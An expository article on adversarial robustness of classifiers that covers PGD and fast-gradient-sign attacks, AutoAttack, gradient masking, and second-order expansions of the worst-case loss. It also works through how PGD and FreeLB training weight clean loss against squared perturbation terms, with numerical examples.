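# Second-order expansions of adversarial loss and the weighting of clean accuracy against robustness

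## What is adversarial loss, and why is it weighed against clean accuracy?

Adversarial loss measures how badly a machine-learning model performs when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Training a model to keep this loss low partly protects it from such tampering, but the model then usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Some researchers studying this problem use calculus to approximate the adversarial loss near the unaltered input with a short formula. The ordinary loss is one of the terms in that formula, so they ask whether the terms could be weighted separately.

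### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, such as a picture written as a list of pixel values, gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Training needs a measure of error that changes smoothly, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and defines the loss as −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 90% and about 4.6 when p is 1%. The loss on an unaltered input is the clean loss, ℓ(x).

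Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a deep network could misclassify an image after a barely visible change, found by maximising the network's prediction error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example, a photograph of a panda. The network labels the photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that a human can't tell from the original.

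*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an input x that the model classifies correctly. Adding a perturbation δ produces an adversarial example if x + δ is still a valid input (for example, with pixel values between 0 and 1), lies within a distance ε of x, and the model gives a wrong class the highest score. The number ε is the perturbation budget.

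The budget limits the size of the perturbation δ, which depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation within a common ℓ∞ budget can exceed a common ℓ2 budget. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use for images of that size.

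Neither norm describes real attackers well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but defend the norms because they make the problem precise. They also argue that a model that fails under these small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

### Training against the worst case

The adversarial loss at x is the largest loss an attacker can reach within the budget, that is, the maximum of ℓ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make this maximum small on average:

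minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ]

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max objective standard. The attacker maximizes the loss over δ, and the trainer minimizes that maximum over θ. The objective is appealing because a small enough inner maximum at some input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model there.

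Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a sizeable deep network, so researchers run an attack and use the loss at the δ it produces instead. This loss can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Researchers call both quantities "adversarial loss", which is badly misleading unless the attack is strong.

Each round of training runs the attack on every image in a batch, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies holding each perturbation δ fixed if the loss is smooth and δ truly maximises it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for their networks, but they found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

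### How the standard attack works

Their attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a leftover from minimisation; the attack climbs.) It starts at x or at a random point within the budget and repeats one update k times. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)) ]

and it has three parts. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(xₜ), which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. This is a derivative with respect to the input and not the parameters. Then keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Finally apply the projection Π, which puts any value that has left the allowed range back at the edge of it. The range is centred on the original x and not on the current point, since otherwise the perturbation could grow without limit.

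Take a single pixel at level 100 out of 255, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the sign then flips, because the other pixels have moved and the loss now slopes the other way, the next step takes it back to 106. This ability to change course is what the repeated steps pay for. (For an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens any perturbation that has grown longer than ε.)

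To test how well PGD finds the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture is unproven and based on particular networks, but it has held up reasonably well for models trained the way theirs were.

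PGD reduces to an older attack, x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)), when it takes a single step from x with a step size equal to the whole budget ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method. It uses the sign of the gradient because that would be the best choice if the loss were linear in the input. With gradient g, a perturbation δ would then change the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …. Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε independently of the others, so the loss rises most when each δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because thousands of such changes, each too small to see, add up to a large change in the loss.

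Real losses are curved, however, so a single long step can miss the point of highest loss. Training on the single-step attack alone sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to nearly 0% while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, occasionally above accuracy on clean images.

### Straight lines and curves

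Replacing the loss by a straight line is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a function f of one variable, near a point a, it reads

f(a + h) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)h

where f′(a) is the slope at a. The second-order expansion adds a term for the bend, using the second derivative f″(a), the rate at which the slope itself changes:

f(a + h) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)h + ½f″(a)h²

A useful example is f(u) = log(1 + eᵘ), the loss of a simple two-class model, where u is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. At u = 0, the loss is 0.693, the slope is 0.5 and the second derivative is 0.25.

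| Step h | True loss | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.193 | 1.318 |
| 4 | 4.018 | 2.693 | 4.693 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 5.693 | 18.193 |

The second-order formula is nearly exact for a short step. At h = 10 it is much worse than the straight line, because the true loss has straightened out while the formula keeps curving. So an extra term improves the approximation only close to the starting point, and how close depends on the function.

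An image has thousands of variables, and the same formula carries over with bigger objects in it:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

The vector g is the input gradient, ∇ℓ(x), and gᵀδ is the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … from the argument above. H is the input Hessian, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in coordinate i changes as coordinate j moves. δᵀHδ is a single number that depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of δ. One backward pass through the network computes g. The full H for a 32-by-32 colour image has about 9.4 million entries, so in practice people avoid writing it out.

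### What adversarial training costs

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports results for two reference models trained without the loss it proposes. Both are ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network classifies 94.64% of clean test images correctly, but 0% under AutoAttack, a strong battery of attacks, at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training on ten-step PGD raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.33%, but lowers clean accuracy to 81.53% and increases training time from 0.57 to 2.34 hours.

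The network gains 48 points of robust accuracy and loses 13 points of clean accuracy, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors are equally harmful and every attack is as strong as AutoAttack, the adversarially trained network gets more images right overall only when more than about 21% of its inputs are under attack. Few systems are attacked that often. Errors that an attacker chooses may do far more harm than random ones, though, which would lower the threshold. Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy in every evaluation for a similar reason: any loss of it may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and their consequences mild. Why the loss occurs is contested.

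### Can one trust a robust accuracy?

A robust accuracy is only as good as the attack behind it. You and Lee's adversarially trained network scores 52.99% under ten-step PGD, nearly five points above its AutoAttack figure. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choice of attack and its settings out of the hands of whoever proposes a defence. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls;
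- the same algorithm run on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 published models without built-in randomness and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten points for 13 of the models. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

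The large drops often come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial examples still exist. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, but it raises the probability of the correct class on most images so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein showed the effect on one published network by dividing its scores, which was enough to make PGD work again. In their most extreme case, clean accuracy was 93.52%, while accuracy under attack was 89.48% with the PGD variant that uses cross-entropy and 0% with the variant that uses the other loss.

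Masking was common in the years when most defences appeared. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two that did not. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The risk of masking is particularly high for methods based on Taylor expansion, because they may train the model to have small derivatives at x, which can occur with either a flat, robust loss or a masked one.

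A simple sanity check is to increase the perturbation budget ε. A larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows, so robust accuracy should never rise with ε, and eventually it has to reach zero. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which reduces the classifier to chance accuracy, or 10% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Mądry and colleagues used this reasoning to challenge an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. If robust accuracy levels off above zero as ε grows, the attack is failing and the model may not be robust.

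Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual checks for masking, including this one, don't catch every case.

### One loss inside the other

Researchers have mixed the two losses since the single-step attack was introduced. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on half clean loss and half adversarial loss. They said that one half was their initial guess and worked well enough that they didn't try other weights. The adversarial loss can be written as ℓ(x) + R, where ℓ(x) is the clean loss and R is the increase caused by the perturbation. A mixture with weight λ on adversarial loss and 1 − λ on clean loss then equals ℓ(x) + λR, so the clean loss always counts in full and λ scales only the increase.

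This decomposition holds for any attack and any model. A Taylor expansion should be more useful because it gives a formula for R in terms of the gradient, the Hessian and the perturbation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this expansion for text classifiers in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*. They conclude that the usual adversarial losses already contain the clean loss, and propose learning the weights on the loss terms during training. The general idea to be tested is theirs. If adversarial loss is clean loss plus another term, weighting the two separately might improve robustness with a smaller drop in clean accuracy.

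## What does a second-order expansion of the worst-case loss contain?

The formula ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ holds for one fixed perturbation. An attacker chooses the perturbation, though, and the best choice depends on the gradient, the Hessian and the budget. So the increase R, the gap between adversarial and clean loss, calls for an expansion of the maximum itself in powers of ε. For a smooth loss, an ℓ2 budget and a nonzero gradient, it is

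max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + (ε²/2) · gᵀHg/‖g‖² + terms of order ε³

For an ℓ∞ budget, if no entry of the gradient is zero, it is

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + (ε²/2) · sign(g)ᵀH sign(g) + terms of order ε³

Here ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The clean loss ℓ(x) measures how well the model fits the example. The term in ε measures slope, or how fast the loss rises as the input starts to move. The term in ε² measures curvature along the direction of attack, and is positive if the rise speeds up and negative if it slows down.

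### The slope term and the dual norm

The slope term is the largest value that the linear part gᵀδ can take when δ has size at most ε. It equals ε times the dual norm of the gradient g, which is the largest value of gᵀu over all u of size at most 1.

Suppose the gradient is g = (3, −4). Under an ℓ2 budget, the best unit step is (0.6, −0.8), which points along g and gains 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, the Euclidean length of g. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move both coordinates by a full unit, so the best step is (1, −1), which gains 7, or ‖g‖₁. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker puts the whole change into the steepest coordinate and gains 4, or ‖g‖∞. The ℓ2 norm is therefore its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

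*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the best direction for every p. Coordinate i moves with the sign of gᵢ, by an amount proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1)). As p grows, the exponent shrinks to zero and all coordinates move equally far, which is the fast gradient sign method. As p falls towards 1, the perturbation concentrates on the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|.

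The choice of norm makes a big difference for images. If an image has 3,072 values and the gradient is spread evenly over them, ‖g‖₁ is about 55 times ‖g‖.

### Why the gradient direction is good enough

Write the perturbation as δ = εu, where u has length at most 1. On the quadratic model of the loss, the attacker gains

ε gᵀu + (ε²/2) uᵀHu

When ε is small, the linear part dominates, so the best u is close to û = g/‖g‖. Substituting û into both parts gives the ℓ2 formula above. But the loss may curve upwards more sharply in another direction, and the attacker could tilt the perturbation towards it.

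Suppose the attacker turns u by a small angle φ away from û, towards a perpendicular unit direction v. The linear part shrinks by about ε‖g‖φ²/2, and the curvature part grows by about ε²φ · vᵀHû. The best compromise is φ = ε · vᵀHû/‖g‖, and the net gain there is ε³(vᵀHû)²/(2‖g‖). So tilting matters only at order ε³, and the second-order formula can ignore it. (A multi-step attack picks up some of this tilt, because it recomputes the gradient after each step.)

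The corners of an ℓ∞ box make the argument simpler. At the corner ε · sign(g), pulling coordinate i back from the edge lowers the linear term in proportion to |gᵢ|. If |gᵢ| is larger than ε times the sum of the absolute values in row i of H, for every i, then no other point in the box gives a higher value of the quadratic model. One tiny gradient entry can break this condition, and among 3,072 entries there will probably be some. One such entry usually has little effect, but many together can matter.

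Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proves a similar result for an attacker who may shift the whole data distribution as long as its Wasserstein distance from the original stays within the budget. This distance is roughly the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. The direction that is best at first order again gives the worst case correctly to second order, provided that the gradient stays away from zero. Earlier work had only an upper bound at that order. The theorem also assumes a concavity condition that squared error and logistic loss don't meet, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the cases below.

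For the same kind of attacker, *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) shows that, as the budget grows from zero, the lowest adversarial loss any model can reach rises at a rate given by an average of gradient norms. This rate can be computed at the model with the lowest clean loss, so retraining against the attacker gains nothing to first order unless several models share that loss. In that case, the one with the smallest average gradient norm is the best choice.

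### When the gradient vanishes

The ℓ2 formula divides by ‖g‖², so it fails at a point where the loss is flat. The slope term is then zero, and the attacker simply looks for the direction of sharpest upward curvature. Let κ be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in that direction. The adversarial loss becomes

ℓ(x) + (ε²/2) · max(κ, 0) + terms of order ε³

If κ is negative, x sits on a local peak of the loss and the attacker does best to leave the input alone.

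The ℓ2 formula can also fail when the gradient is small. For example, a two-pixel image might have g = (0.1, 0), no curvature along the first pixel and a curvature of κ = 10 along the second. With ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010, because H contributes nothing in the direction of g. Moving only the second pixel raises the quadratic model by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.050. The best perturbation is about (0.01, 0.0995) and raises it by 0.0505, so the formula misses four fifths of the increase. In this example, the formula is correct only for ε up to ‖g‖/κ = 0.01.

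The formula cannot exceed the quadratic model's maximum, because it is that model's value at one permitted perturbation. Maximising slope and curvature separately and adding the results gives an upper bound, here 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060. In *SOAR*, Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) considered this bound and decided against it. The directions of steepest slope and greatest curvature generally differ, so no single perturbation achieves both maxima.

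### Balls are easy and boxes are hard

Maximising the quadratic model exactly over an ℓ2 ball is known as the trust-region problem, after optimisation methods that rely on a quadratic model only within some distance of the current point. The problem is not convex when the loss curves upwards in some direction. Non-convex problems are usually hard, but Song (2021), in *Local Optimality Conditions for a Class of Hidden Convex Optimization*, credits Ye with showing that an algorithm can solve this one in polynomial time.

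Xia (2019), in *A survey of hidden convex optimization*, gives a short explanation. Rotate the axes so that they line up with the eigenvectors of H. A ball looks the same after rotation, and each new coordinate yᵢ now contributes cᵢyᵢ + ½hᵢyᵢ², where cᵢ is a component of the gradient and hᵢ an eigenvalue. The attacker gives yᵢ the same sign as cᵢ, so only the square zᵢ = yᵢ² remains to choose:

maximise the sum of |cᵢ|√zᵢ + ½hᵢzᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and the zᵢ adding up to at most ε²

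The square root is concave and everything else is linear in zᵢ, so any local maximum of this new problem is global, and standard methods find it.

Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, state the conditions that a solution must meet. With the signs turned round for maximisation, δ is a global maximum exactly when some number μ satisfies

(μI − H)δ = g, μ ≥ max(κ, 0), and μ(ε − ‖δ‖) = 0

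where I is the identity matrix. For a small budget μ is roughly ‖g‖/ε, which is so large that H barely matters, and δ points along the gradient. This recovers the expansion by another route. As the budget grows, μ falls towards κ and δ turns towards the directions of high curvature. The two-pixel image is an example of what optimisers call the hard case. Its gradient has no component along the most curved direction, so μ gets stuck at κ = 10. Carmon and Duchi deal with such cases by adding a little randomness, for example to the gradient.

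This requires only products of H with vectors, not H itself. The product Hv is approximately the change in the gradient between x and x + tv, divided by t, for some small t. Carmon and Duchi prove that projected gradient steps on the quadratic reach its global maximum under mild conditions. These are the steps of an ℓ2 PGD attack, except that the attack also rescales the gradient. For methods that search among combinations of g, Hg, H²g and so on, Carmon and Duchi show that the number of products needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of inputs.

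The rotation trick doesn't work for an ℓ∞ budget, because a rotated box no longer lines up with the axes. Maximising a quadratic over a box is in fact NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also solve a huge family of problems that most computer scientists think have none. One of them is MAX-CUT: divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a text on optimisation for machine learning, sketches the connection. Set Hᵢⱼ = −1 if a link joins points i and j, and 0 otherwise. Let δᵢ = 1 put point i in one group and δᵢ = −1 put it in the other. Then ½δᵀHδ is the number of links between the groups minus the number within them, so whoever maximises it over the box has solved MAX-CUT. (Points inside the box don't help, since the diagonal of H is zero and some corner always does at least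 as well.)

Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019) note in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* that a Hessian with a single direction of upward curvature is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Even approximating a local optimum is NP-hard in general, according to *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023).

Hladík et al. found an exception. If H has a fixed rank r (the number of independent directions in which the loss curves), their method takes polynomial time, solving on the order of n^(2r+1) linear programs for n variables. The input Hessian of an image classifier can have a low rank. For a piecewise linear network with ten classes, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has rank at most nine almost everywhere. But with n = 3,072 and r = 9, the method would need about 10⁶⁶ linear programs, which is far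 too many to solve.

The ℓ∞ expansion avoids the problem by assuming that the gradient term dominates the curvature term, so the signs of the gradient identify the corner of the box where the loss is highest. Ma and colleagues instead replace the box with the smallest ball that contains it, which gives a tractable but looser bound.

### Squared error with a linear model

For one common model the expansion is exact at any budget. Let a linear model predict wᵀx for a target y, with residual r = wᵀx − y and loss r². A perturbation changes the residual to r + wᵀδ. The attacker can make wᵀδ any number between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ now stands for the dual norm, and will choose the end that pushes the residual further from zero. The adversarial loss is therefore

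(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖²

The three terms are the clean loss, the slope term and the curvature term. With r = 0.5, ‖w‖ = 3 and ε = 0.1, they add up to 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.64. There are no higher-order terms because the loss is quadratic in the input and the same perturbation maximizes both the slope and curvature terms. The gradient 2rw is parallel to w, and the Hessian 2wwᵀ has curvature only along w.

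If the model fits the example perfectly, r is zero and the first two terms vanish, but the attacker can still cause a loss of 0.09. Ma and colleagues construct a case where this happens. Their data vary along only one of d input coordinates, so gradient descent learns the weight for that coordinate and leaves the others at their random initial values. The clean loss falls to zero, but an attacker who changes the unused coordinates can still cause a loss that grows with ε²d². Their loss is ½r², so initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 coordinates would give an average loss under attack of about 0.30.

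Many models tie for zero clean loss in this example, and the slope term can't separate them, since the gradient is zero at every data point for all of them. Only the curvature term favours the models with small unused weights. (Ma and colleagues write their penalty with r where the formula above has |r|. They fix the signs of the attack in advance, and if r is negative that attack is not the worst one.)

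The formula also links adversarial training to older methods in statistics. In *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) study linear regression with more weights than data points and noise-free targets. They prove that adversarial training under an ℓ∞ budget is equivalent in this setting to LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 budget leads to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of their squares. Each penalty matches its budget through the dual norm. For example, the amount an ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear prediction is proportional to ‖w‖₁.

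The exactness depends on having a single output. Lyu and colleagues point out that with several outputs, finding the worst perturbation is not trivial even for linear regression. The loss is still quadratic, but different outputs may be most sensitive in different directions, so the attacker must solve the full trust-region or box problem.

### Logistic loss at margin 1

Classifiers use losses that are not quadratic, so their expansions have an error. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The margin m is the label times the score wᵀx, and is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the function from the earlier table with u = −m. It falls as the margin grows, so the attacker lowers the margin as far as the budget allows, to m − ε‖w‖. This gives the true adversarial loss without running any attack:

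log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖)))

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, derived the second-order version for an ℓ2 budget while studying mixup, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples. If s is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, the expansion is

ℓ(x) + ε s‖w‖ + (ε²/2) s(1 − s)‖w‖²

For m = 1, the wrong class has probability s = 0.2689, and s(1 − s) = 0.1966. Let ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The clean loss is 0.3133. Adding the slope term of 0.1345 gives 0.4477, and adding the curvature term of 0.0246 gives 0.4723. The true worst-case loss is 0.4741, so the curvature term reduces the underestimate from 0.0263 to 0.0018.

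| Budget ε | Clean loss + slope | Clean loss + slope + curvature | True adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3805 | 0.3866 | 0.3869 |
| 0.5 | 0.4477 | 0.4723 | 0.4741 |
| 1 | 0.5822 | 0.6805 | 0.6931 |

Halving the budget divides the first-order error by about four and the second-order error by about eight, as expected for errors of order ε² and ε³. At ε = 1 the margin reaches zero, where the classifier is about to make a mistake, and the second-order value is still within 2% of the true worst-case loss. A margin of 1 is a favorable case, however. The expansion can be badly wrong on examples that the model classifies with great confidence, because s is close to zero there and the slope and curvature terms nearly vanish.

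The probability s also appears in all three terms, since the clean loss is −log(1 − s). Training that lowers s on a correctly classified example therefore lowers the slope and curvature terms too, even if ‖w‖ stays the same. For squared error, the residual r similarly appears in both the clean loss and the slope term. One can weight the terms separately even though they are not separate properties of the model.

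### From noise to gradient penalties

Penalties on input gradients are older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted small changes in the input to leave a network's output unchanged, because they expected such a network to do better on new data. They added a term to the training loss that depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its input. The method is called "double" backpropagation because training then has to differentiate those derivatives again, with respect to the parameters.

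Another line of work started from random noise. Adding noise to the inputs during training was known to improve a network's accuracy on new data, and *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) used a Taylor expansion to explain why. The noise has mean zero, so the linear term averages to zero, leaving a penalty proportional to the noise variance η². Bishop credits this result to Webb.

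The penalty contains second derivatives of the network, which can be arbitrarily negative, so it is unsafe to minimise directly. The curvature term in the adversarial expansion carries a similar risk. Bishop showed that for small noise and plenty of data, the second-derivative part vanishes to leading order at the network that minimises the total loss. This leaves only a sum of squared first derivatives, which is never negative.

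Attacks differ from random noise mainly in the linear term, which averages to zero under noise but is made as large as possible by an attacker. In the earlier regression example, with r = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 3, an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 raised the loss by 0.39. If the model has 3,072 inputs, random noise of the same typical length raises the loss by 0.09/3,072 on average, or about 0.00003. A model that is almost unaffected by noise can therefore still be very easy to attack.

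In 2015, Lyu and colleagues connected the two lines of work by replacing the loss in the min-max objective with its first-order expansion, which gives the clean loss plus ε times the dual norm of the loss's input gradient. As far as they knew, this was the first general method for penalising that gradient in complex models, though Drucker and Le Cun had used a very similar method in 1992.

They also wrote down the curvature term for an ℓ2 budget, but then approximated H by ggᵀ, which turns the term into ½ε²‖g‖². From this they concluded that the second-order term largely repeats the first-order term. The approximation holds on average for a linear classifier if the labels are distributed according to the model's probabilities, but it can be poor for a single example. In the margin-1 case, it gives a second-order term of 0.0090 instead of 0.0246.

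Several groups later penalised the norm of the input gradient specifically to improve robustness. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) lists Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) and Finlay and Oberman (2019). It proposes penalising the Hessian as well, on the grounds that a second-order approximation describes the model better near each input.

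## How does the loss after a multi-step attack split into a clean term and squared perturbations?

In practice, adversarial training uses the perturbation that PGD reaches after k steps, which need not be the worst one within the budget. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the loss at that point by expanding the loss afresh at every step:

ℓ(xₖ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (1/α)(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²)

Here xₖ is the input after the last step, α is the step size, and δₜ is the change in the input at step t, so the total perturbation is δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ. The formula contains squares but no Hessian.

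### Expanding one step at a time

The derivation assumes that each step moves the input by α times the current gradient, without taking signs, rescaling or projecting. Write gₜ for the input gradient at xₜ, and let the attack start at x₀ = x. Then

δₜ = α gₜ₋₁ and xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + δₜ

The argument works backwards from the end of the attack. The last step goes from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ, and a first-order expansion around xₖ₋₁ gives

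ℓ(xₖ) ≈ ℓ(xₖ₋₁) + gₖ₋₁ᵀδₖ

The step is α times the gradient, so the gradient is δₖ/α. Substituting this turns the product into a square:

ℓ(xₖ) ≈ ℓ(xₖ₋₁) + (1/α)‖δₖ‖²

The same two moves turn ℓ(xₖ₋₁) into ℓ(xₖ₋₂) + (1/α)‖δₖ₋₁‖². Repeating them for the earlier steps gives the clean term ℓ(x) plus one squared perturbation term for each of the k steps.

Each squared step contains α², so the penalty equals α(‖g₀‖² + … + ‖gₖ₋₁‖²) and shrinks in proportion to α despite the factor 1/α. If the attack starts from a random point near x, the first term is the loss at that point, which only approximates the clean loss.

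For example, if the input is a single number x and the loss is x²/2, the gradient is x. If the attack starts at x = 1 and takes k = 3 steps with step size α = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 1.1.

| Step t | Input before the step | δₜ | δₜ²/α | Split after the step | True loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.6000 | 0.6050 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.1210 | 0.7210 | 0.7321 |
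| 3 | 1.21 | 0.121 | 0.1464 | 0.8674 | 0.8858 |

The split comes within about 2% of the true final loss. With α = 1, however, each step doubles the input, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. The true final loss is 32, but the split gives 0.5 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.5, which is about a third too low.

### FreeLB and the weights on the steps

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so attacks of this kind on text models perturb embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words or pieces of words inside the model. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) perturbed embeddings to make language models more accurate on ordinary text. Their method raised the score of BERT-base, a widely used text model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

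PGD training uses only the loss at the end of the attack, while FreeLB uses the average loss over several points along the way. This adds little computation, because the backward pass that computes the input gradient for the next step can also compute the parameter gradients. FreeLB collects these parameter gradients during the attack and updates the model once with their average.

Zhu and colleagues write the FreeLB loss as the average of ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(xₖ) and apply the PGD split to each of them. The first square, ‖δ₁‖², appears in all k losses, since every later point includes the first step. The last square appears only in ℓ(xₖ). In general ‖δᵢ‖² appears in k − i + 1 of the k losses, so

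(1/k)(ℓ(x₁) + … + ℓ(xₖ)) ≈ ℓ(x) + (1/α) · sum over i of ((k − i + 1)/k)‖δᵢ‖²

For k = 3 the weights on the three squares are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. In the worked example with α = 0.1, the average loss is 0.7409 and the split gives 0.7295.

PGD's k squares each have weight 1, so their weights add up to k. FreeLB's add up to (k + (k − 1) + … + 1)/k = (k + 1)/2. With three steps the totals are 3 and 2, and for long attacks FreeLB's total is about half of PGD's. The clean loss has weight 1 in both methods. Zhu and colleagues use these totals to explain why PGD made their models more robust than FreeLB did but also lowered clean accuracy more.

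The original FreeLB algorithm, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, instead averages the losses at x₀, …, xₖ₋₁, where x₀ is a random starting point. It computes the final perturbation but never trains on it, because the loss at xₖ would need another pass through the network. Step i therefore appears in only k − i of the k losses, so its weight is (k − i)/k and the weights total (k − 1)/2. For k = 3 the total is 1 instead of 2. In the worked example, starting at exactly 1, the average loss falls from 0.7409 to 0.6124. PGD still has the larger total, so the explanation still holds, but the gap between the methods is wider than the published formula implies.

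The totals are also comparable only between attacks with the same step size. When the steps are short, all the gradients along the way are close to g, so the PGD penalty is roughly kα‖g‖², which depends only on the product of the number of steps and the step size. Six steps of size 0.05 have a total of 6, twice that of three steps of size 0.1, but the penalty in the worked example barely changes, from 0.367 to 0.388.

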